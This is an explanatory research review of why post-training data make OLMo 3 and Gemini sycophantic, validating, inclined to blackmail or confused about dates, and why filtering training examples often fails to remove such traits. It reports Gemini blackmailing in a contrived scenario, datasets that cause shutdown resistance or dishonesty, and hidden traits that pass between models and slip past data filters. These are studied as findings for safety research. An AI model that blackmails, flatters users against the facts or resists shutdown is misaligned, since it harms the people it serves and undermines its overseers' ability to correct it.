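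### Why a judge reading single pairs misses it

Judged by their content, OLMo 3's preference pairs teach the model to correct users, and someone reading them would find almost nothing to object to. Only 4% of the pairs contain more than one exchange with the user. Blank's team found 11 factual corrections by users in those, and the model never gave up a correct answer in response. The team also had Claude Sonnet 5 score how far each response in the dataset agreed with the user, without showing it which one was chosen. Agreement was slightly less common among chosen responses (5.9%) than rejected ones (6.4%). When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

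An effect too small to notice in a single pair can still be strong across the dataset. Suppose a phrase associated with a tendency to yield appears in 21% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. A judge who finds it in one response learns almost nothing, because the phrase is harmless and nearly as common in rejected responses. But over 125,000 pairs, it appears about 1,250 more times in chosen responses, roughly six times the variation expected by chance. During training, the random differences mostly cancel, while the small surplus always pushes the model in the same direction. Nobody has identified such a phrase in OLMo 3's data, and it is still unknown how a contrast between ordinary answers leads to yielding under pressure.

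A better judge would not solve this, because in most of the Qwen3 pairs the chosen response is better, so the label is right. The pairs share their authorship, which a judge can't identify from the text.

Two methods of scoring individual pairs also failed. The researchers adapted the probe method that had worked for harmful compliance in OLMo 2, but removing up to 60,000 of the pairs it selected did not reduce sycophancy. They also tried logit-linear selection, which ranks pairs by how much an instruction to yield to pressure makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Student models trained on the top 25,000 Qwen3 pairs were at most 3 points more sycophantic than those trained on 25,000 random pairs. In an older preference mixture, the same method did find pairs that increased sycophancy, so it can work when some pairs matter more than others.

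The switching rate grew steadily with the size of the random subset of Qwen3 pairs. It was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000, and 31.1% with 75,000, which is about the same as after the official DPO stage.

For data like these, a developer should trace the whole group of pairs that share a chosen model and a rejected model. The developer can measure both models' sycophancy before generating any data, which takes far less computation than scoring 125,000 gradients. For pairs written by many models, Blank and colleagues use a weighted average for each side. If a model with a sycophancy rate of 45% wrote 1,000 of the chosen responses and one with a rate of 5% wrote 3,000, the chosen side has a rate of 15%. The retraining test then keeps the prompts and replaces one side's responses with another model's. The method requires a record of which model wrote each response. The researchers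 could not calculate the averages for Tülu 3 because its preference data don't specify the models.

The proposed remedy is to take both responses from models with similar levels of sycophancy, for instance by having a judge choose from a large pool. This may make the pairs less useful, because the gap in quality between the two Qwen3 models also makes them useful. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions varied little as long as the stronger model was preferred, but the study does not report the effect on general helpfulness.

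### How the findings fit together

Yang and Blank tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints but reached nearly opposite conclusions about preference training. The main reason is probably that they measured different behaviours. This table combines their results for OLMo 3, in per cent.

| Behaviour | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user names no other (Blank) | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
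| Drops a correct answer when the user names a wrong one (Blank) | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| Drops a correct answer in SycEval (Yang) | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion (Yang) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Validates people whom an online community judged to be in the wrong (Yang) | 74.0 | 87.6 | 82.4 |
| Accepts the same people's framing of events (Yang) | 87.7 | 70.5 | 74.3 |

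Blank's team also tried six challenges that named a wrong answer. OLMo 3 gave in to them almost every time after SFT, so DPO could hardly raise the rate. Every challenge in SycEval also names a wrong answer, which may be why Yang's team saw only a small rise. Neither team ran both tests under the same conditions, and SycEval also allows longer answers. Still, the results suggest that OLMo 3 already tended to adopt a user's answer after SFT, and that DPO made it more likely to abandon its own answer when the user offered no alternative.

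The last two rows changed in opposite directions during DPO, which made the model more likely to comfort people who had behaved badly but less likely to accept their account of what had happened. A query that averaged the two would show little change.

Prompts written to elicit sycophancy can also fail to elicit the kind being studied. When Blank's team told the SFT model to yield to social pressure, its switching rate rose by 16 points. Telling it to be extremely sycophantic and always agree with the user raised the rate by only 0.8 points. Sycophancy also depends on context. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, placing a matching user profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, with a range of 0.3 to 21.4. A behaviour query should therefore represent one kind of sycophancy, in the setting where it causes trouble.

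The findings also concern different questions about cause. Yang and colleagues found that in most of their tests, sycophancy reached most of its final level before preference training. That doesn't limit how much a particular preference dataset can affect sycophancy, as Tülu 3's two sets of responses show. An average over nine comparisons describes only the datasets that three developers happened to use. Preference data can amplify a behaviour that began earlier in training, and the GPT-4o update appears to be an example, since users had an earlier version of the same model that behaved better.

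The evidence on human preferences is still incomplete. Chatbot Arena voters favour agreement with some invalid claims, but none of these three 2026 studies trained a model on human votes and then measured its sycophancy. A direct test would be to train one copy of an SFT checkpoint on all the votes and another on the same number of votes with the suspect comparisons replaced.

SmolLM3 provides a test of the authorship explanation. Judging by its name, one of its two preference subsets pairs responses from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the same combination that made OLMo 3 more sycophantic, but none of SmolLM3's three scores rose during preference training. However, that subset trained the model's reasoning mode, which Yang's team had switched off for SycEval, and the SycEval challenges all named a wrong answer. Repeating Blank's challenges on SmolLM3's checkpoints with reasoning switched on would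 show whether the effect also occurs in another developer's pipeline.

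## When no small set of examples is responsible

As a group, the Qwen3 preference pairs made OLMo 3 more sycophantic, but no scoring method could identify the pairs that mattered most. Filtering ordinary SFT data has a similar problem. In work published in July 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tried to remove seven behaviours from OLMo 3 by deleting the examples that attribution methods ranked highest. For most behaviours, deleting random examples worked about as well.

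### Filtering OLMo 3's SFT data

To make repeated retraining practical, the researchers trained the 7B mid-trained checkpoint with LoRA on a 1% sample of OLMo 3 Think's SFT data. The sample had about 25,000 examples and kept the original mix of categories but left out very long texts. The resulting model is a rough substitute for the official SFT model. A judge rated 49% of its test answers as usable assistant replies, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained checkpoint and 98% for the official model.

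They looked for behaviours on which the SFT model differed from the mid-trained one. The final list was using bold text and other formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, siding with the Chinese government, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers to 100 questions for each behaviour.

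Four kinds of score ranked the training examples:

- For the probe, a larger OLMo model wrote responses that strongly showed or avoided the behaviour. A linear classifier learned to separate their activations, and its direction gave each training example a score.
- The activation method measured how SFT had shifted the model's activations on prompts that bring out the behaviour, then looked for training examples with a similar shift.
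- EK-FAC estimated each example's influence from gradients.
- An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and scored it from −5 to 5.

The researchers removed the top 10% of each ranking, and in a second round the top 25%, and retrained from the mid-trained checkpoint. Outside refusal, removal appeared to work only for the ethical frameworks probe, but that model also scored like the mid-trained checkpoint on all the other behaviours, probably because the training had failed to produce an assistant.

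Only about 50 of the 25,000 examples (0.2%) contain some version of the phrase "your feelings are valid". Each filter removed at least 2,500 examples, yet the retrained models used the phrase as often as before.

Refusal did respond to filtering, and the probe and the judge worked best. Safety prompts make up about 4% of the full dataset, which would be roughly 1,000 examples in the sample, so the top 10% could include them all. Rosser and Lee also trained a model only on coding problems, and it refused no more than the mid-trained checkpoint. When they added the top 25% of the judge's or the probe's ranking to the coding data, refusals returned, and the model refused more than one trained without the top 10%. Removing this kind of data reduced refusals and adding it increased them, which is good evidence that the data caused the behaviour.

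### A control with known bad data

The filters might have failed because the scores were poor. To check, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used each method to remove half of the mixture.

| Examples removed | Bad examples among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.7% |
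| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| All the bad examples, by source | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge and the probe can clearly remove a behaviour that comes from a distinct group of examples. EK-FAC beat random removal by only 1.8 points, which is about one standard error with 800 answers per model. It caught more of the bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, so the number of bad examples a filter catches does not reliably predict its effect.

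This control is much easier than the main experiment because half of the data are bad and all the bad examples concern money. It shows that the tools can find an obvious source, but not whether they can find a subtle one. Random removal halved the number of bad examples but reduced misalignment by only a quarter, which may help explain why filtering fails.

### Coding data and bold text

Rosser and Lee next trained the mid-trained checkpoint on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Every behaviour except refusal still appeared, including presenting both sides of political issues, although bold text and validation of feelings were weaker.

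Two asterisks mark bold text in the training data, so the researchers could run a test without any attribution score. They deleted the asterisks and retrained the model, and the share of answers with bold text did not fall.

A reader who quickly repeated this experiment with Claude's help found that removing bold text from the right part of the data did reduce the model's use of it. The reader believed that the original experiment had changed only the coding data. The reader also found bold text in 69% of the mid-trained model's answers when the prompts used the chat format, compared with 29% in the original experiment. If the higher figure is right, the model had much less to learn from SFT. The reader warned that the questions may have differed and that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways, but the bold-text result now looks less secure than the rest.

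Another reader objected to the post's title, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, and one of the researchers agreed that the work does not apply to pretraining. Filtering can work well at that stage. Anthropic used a classifier to remove harmful information from pretraining data and trained models from scratch on the rest, which reduced their harmful knowledge without otherwise weakening them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found filtering ten times as robust against adversarial fine-tuning as a leading method for making a trained model forget. A model learns a technical procedure mainly from texts that describe it, whereas many kinds of text can encourage a general habit.

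### Seven explanations for Gemini's traits

Filtering the SFT data worked surprisingly poorly as a way to change Gemini's safety properties, even though Google DeepMind had found that the model has most of them by the end of SFT. In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, Google DeepMind tests seven explanations on three traits: the date confusion described earlier, blackmail in a contrived scenario, and negative emotion, which a judge rates from 0 to 10 while a simulated user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong.

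The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on responses to the same 10,000 OLMo prompts, varying which model wrote the responses. The table lists the seven explanations and the evidence on each.

| Explanation | Why the trait would survive filtering | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalisation | The filter misses mild examples, and these teach the stronger form | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unrelated text from a model with the same starting weights carries the trait | Unlikely, because the two Gemini models have different starting weights |
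| Persona from pretraining | SFT tells the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts what it read about Gemini in pretraining | Simple versions are unlikely, because the three traits behaved differently |
| Persona from SFT | The remaining examples still imply an assistant with the trait | Still possible, with mild support |
| Gaps in the prompts | No SFT prompt covers the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Not the main cause of date confusion or blackmail, but possible for negative emotion |
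| Misleading prompts | The choice of prompts teaches the trait even if every response is good | Not the main cause of date confusion or blackmail |
| Fixed by pretraining | Any SFT data would produce the trait | Wrong for date confusion and blackmail |

Like date confusion, blackmail appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses and largely disappeared with OLMo's original responses, so the responses must account for the difference. Responses from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, also moved the traits towards the level of whichever model wrote the responses. But the student was consistently less confused about dates than its teacher and more inclined to blackmail, so it was not simply copying the teacher.

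Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's prompts with OLMo's, and the model that wrote the responses made little difference. The cause might be a gap in the prompts, or frustrated responses that occur only on Gemini's own prompts. Pretraining probably also contributes, since OLMo's base model showed significantly less negative emotion after training on the same OLMo data.

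The team then mixed responses from Gemini and OLMo at random. Date confusion rose smoothly as Gemini's share increased, while a smaller share was enough to produce blackmail. The researchers took this as mild evidence for a persona, because the trait seems to depend on something that accumulates across the data.

The 540 prompts on which either model role-played affected blackmail much as the date prompts affected date confusion. Using Gemini's responses on those prompts and OLMo's elsewhere produced blackmail. Using OLMo's responses on those prompts and Gemini's elsewhere removed it, but dropping the prompts and keeping Gemini's other responses hardly reduced it. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a role. Blackmail also had other sources, including Gemini's responses to 89 prompts that involved refusals. These made up less than 1% of the mix but were enough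 to increase blackmail.

These results leave simple generalisation and a persona learned from SFT as the main candidate explanations for both traits, and the experiments cannot distinguish between them. In either case, similar behaviour elsewhere in the data makes up for the examples that filtering removes. A reader of Google DeepMind's post reported a quick test in which Google's open Gemma models showed doubt about the date, but not much more than a Qwen model did, which is a reason for caution about where the date trait comes from.

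### Substitutes and weak contributions

Suppose 5,000 similar examples teach a model to validate users' feelings, and any 50 of them are enough, but fewer than 50 have no effect. The middle column of the table below shows what happens as a developer removes examples. The last column shows what would happen if every example instead added the same small amount to the behaviour.

| Examples removed | Examples left | Behaviour if any 50 suffice | Behaviour if each adds equally |
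|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 100% | 50% |
| 4,500 | 500 | 100% | 10% |
| 4,865 | 135 | 100% | 2.7% |
| 4,960 | 40 | 0% | 0.8% |

If any 50 of the 5,000 examples are enough to teach the behaviour, removing the top 2,500 changes nothing, even though the group as a whole is the cause. Even a filter as good as the judge in the finance control, which caught 97.3% of the bad examples, would miss 135, more than enough to teach the behaviour in full. Each example's leave-one-out influence is zero, and its Shapley value, one five-thousandth of the effect, does not show that removing half of the group would leave the behaviour unchanged.

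Real groups rarely have such a sharp threshold. In the finance data, removing half of the bad examples had some effect, but less than a proportional one. Google DeepMind points out that attribution methods usually estimate the effect of removing a little data. They work well for behaviours that need a few particular examples, but poorly for behaviours that any large enough subset would cause.

If all 25,000 SFT examples contribute weakly and equally to the model presenting both sides of an issue, no ranking can beat chance, and removing any 10% of them weakens the behaviour by about 10%. Consistent with this, Rosser and Lee found that as they removed more data, the behaviour declined at about the same rate whether they removed examples at random or in the order of the judge's ranking. But a smaller dataset may also make the checkpoint a less complete assistant, which would lower the scores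 even if no example taught the behaviour.

An unwanted behaviour can also come from a whole group of examples that look harmless individually. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) describes models that reject true facts when a question has a particular format. It traces such failures to accidental patterns within distinct parts of the training data, such as a link between format and content. A developer who finds such a pattern could then repair the dataset that contains it.

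### Behaviours learned earlier

SFT may also bring out a behaviour the model learned earlier in training. OLMo 3's developers used examples from Tülu 3 in both mid-training and SFT. Kyle O'Brien, of the safety lab Geodesic Research, commented that a good deal of the mid-training data resembles the final SFT mix. Deleting an example from the SFT data therefore leaves close substitutes in the mid-training data.

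SFT can then appear to teach something it did not. Suppose that both checkpoints present two sides in 60% of their usable answers. The mid-trained checkpoint gives a usable answer 14.5% of the time, so its measured rate is 8.7%. The sampled SFT model gives one 49% of the time, so its measured rate is 29%. The measured rate more than triples, although the share of usable answers that present two sides has not changed.

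Rosser and Lee tested for this in two ways. They started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," which is how it often begins anyway, and they compared only answers the judge had rated usable. Both moved the mid-trained model closer to the SFT model on all the behaviours and closed the gap completely for some. Sizeable gaps remained for bold text, validation of feelings and refusal, and the opening "Okay," did not increase refusal at all. Coding data alone had also brought out these three behaviours least.

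In a further test, they cut off the official SFT model's answers just before a behaviour appeared, then had both that model and the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model already showed most of the behaviours except validation and refusal, so the model seems to have learned those two during SFT. But filtering worked only for refusal, so a behaviour such as validation can be new in a training stage and still have no removable source there.

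The most direct check was to start SFT from the checkpoint before mid-training. That checkpoint gave usable answers only 0.6% of the time and needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant. It then showed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better than before on the two behaviours tested, especially on validation when the researchers removed 10% of the data. Training on coding data alone also reproduced less of the full model's behaviour. The same SFT examples therefore had more effect on a model that had not yet seen similar text, as one would expect if mid-training had already taught some of these behaviours. Even so, the researchers found the effect of filtering surprisingly small.

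When a behaviour comes from earlier data, adding examples may help more than removing them. O'Brien recalls that in the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments, removing almost all discussion of AI from a 7B model's pretraining data made the model only modestly better aligned, while adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI helped far more.

### Traits that pass through a model's style

The text a model writes can pass on traits to a model trained on it, even when nobody can see those traits in the text. In the best-known experiment, by Alex Cloud and colleagues in 2025, a model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that referred to owls and trained a second copy of the same model on the rest. The copy came to prefer owls too, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

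*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains subliminal learning in terms of activations. The instruction to love owls has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the teacher's activations. That vector also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student with the same weights can best imitate those numbers by learning a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the data, the student picked up almost none of the trait. Undoing the student's shift along the learned direction removed more than half of the trait. A different model represents concepts differently, so the same numbers rarely teach it the trait.

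In subliminal learning, the signal in each example is weak. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples. The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA sizes and vanished when they trained all the weights. In one test, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

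Subliminal learning in this narrow sense probably doesn't explain the OLMo 3 results. Rosser and Lee used LoRA, but the SFT responses came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and neither model shares OLMo's starting weights.

However, traits can also cross between model families in other ways. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) trained several models on ordinary-looking answers from a teacher model with a hidden liking for some person, country or religion. Most of the students acquired the liking, whatever their model family. None of the main filters flagged more than 6% of the examples, even when the researchers told a judge model exactly what to look for. After that judge filtered the data, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism as its favourite in 66% of answers, compared with 64% after random removal. Having another model paraphrase every response lowered this to 44%.

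This result weakens Google DeepMind's argument against a hidden signal. Different starting weights make subliminal learning improbable, but they do not rule out something like phantom transfer. The neutral pairs that made OLMo 3 sycophantic suggest that preference data can carry such signals too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO training on selected subsets of an ordinary preference dataset passed on sycophancy or misalignment to several different models.

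Nobody has identified what carries the signal in phantom transfer. One of its researchers suggested in a comment that the data favour a persona through many small features that people cannot interpret, and that the OLMo 3 behaviours may persist for the same reason. One of the OLMo 3 researchers replied that the signal is more likely to be subtle meaning, and that an expert on Catholicism might notice that every text leans slightly towards it. Draganov's team did not formally test whether human reviewers could notice this.

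The strength of phantom transfer depended on the share of affected examples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 affected examples out of 5,000 produced transfer as strong as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. If signals in ordinary SFT data work the same way, removing examples at random, or by a ranking that cannot detect the signals, will leave them at full strength, while adding responses from a different model would weaken them.

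Reading the data as a whole may reveal more than judging one example at a time. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small datasets that read like ordinary training data but cause behaviours such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers read a sample of these datasets and, in 63% of trials, picked out a behaviour that the dataset caused. Guessing would give 50%, and a leading language model managed 86%. Ye's team searched for these datasets deliberately, so their number does not show how common accidental ones are. But the paper also cites an accidental case, a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model.

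### When the score is at fault

A poor ranking of training examples can make a removable behaviour look unremovable. Rosser and Lee used the same judge instructions for every behaviour, changing only the description of what to look for. They told the judge to check for signs of deference, hedging and uncritical compliance, and to give most standard coding answers a zero. These instructions suit misaligned advice better than bold text, so the judge's perfect result in the finance control doesn't guarantee good rankings elsewhere.

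*Follow the Gradient* (2026) shows how much rankings can differ. It used gradients and an AI judge separately to filter the Tülu 3 data to protect a model's safety, and the two methods selected different examples, most clearly in mathematics. The gradient method more often removed word problems that carry quantities through a chain of sentences, and kept ones with explicit algebra. The paper suggests this may be because very direct answers reinforce a habit of immediate compliance. A judge looking for unsafe content would not flag such answers.

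Poor scores can't explain everything, though. Training on coding data brought out most of the behaviours without any ranking. Google DeepMind correctly identified the date prompts that mattered, but deleting them had almost no effect.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different result for some change to the data or the starting checkpoint.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
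|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Remove the whole group, then put back a small random part | The behaviour disappears, then returns almost in full |
| Weak contributions | Train on random subsets of different sizes for the same number of steps | The behaviour grows steadily with the amount of data |
| Learned earlier | Run the same SFT from an earlier checkpoint | The behaviour is weaker, or filtering works better |
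| Style of the generating model | Keep the prompts and have another model write the responses | The behaviour changes with the model that wrote them |
| Faulty score | Plant examples as subtle and as rare as the suspected ones | The method ranks them no higher than chance |

Several explanations can hold at once. Gemini's date confusion depends on which model wrote the responses, and the remaining Gemini responses can substitute for the ones the team deleted. As in the abstention experiments, the replacement responses may also have taught the model something new, in this case to accept the date it was given. Replacing the responses with short neutral text instead would show how much of the improvement came from that.

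All the experiments in the table need several training runs per condition. For example, in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter removed one of 1,200 training examples, and the rate at which one student took destructive actions rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. Across three seeds, the average rose only from 35.5% to 41.8%. A researcher who ran only one seed might have concluded that the deleted example had been protecting the model.

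In Rosser and Lee's study, retraining took more time and money than scoring the data, so it makes sense to begin with tests that need no training. A developer can start the earlier checkpoint's answer with a typical opening and compare only usable answers, which takes a few hundred generations. If the gap between the checkpoints closes, the developer can skip the SFT filter and look for the behaviour's source in mid-training or pretraining.
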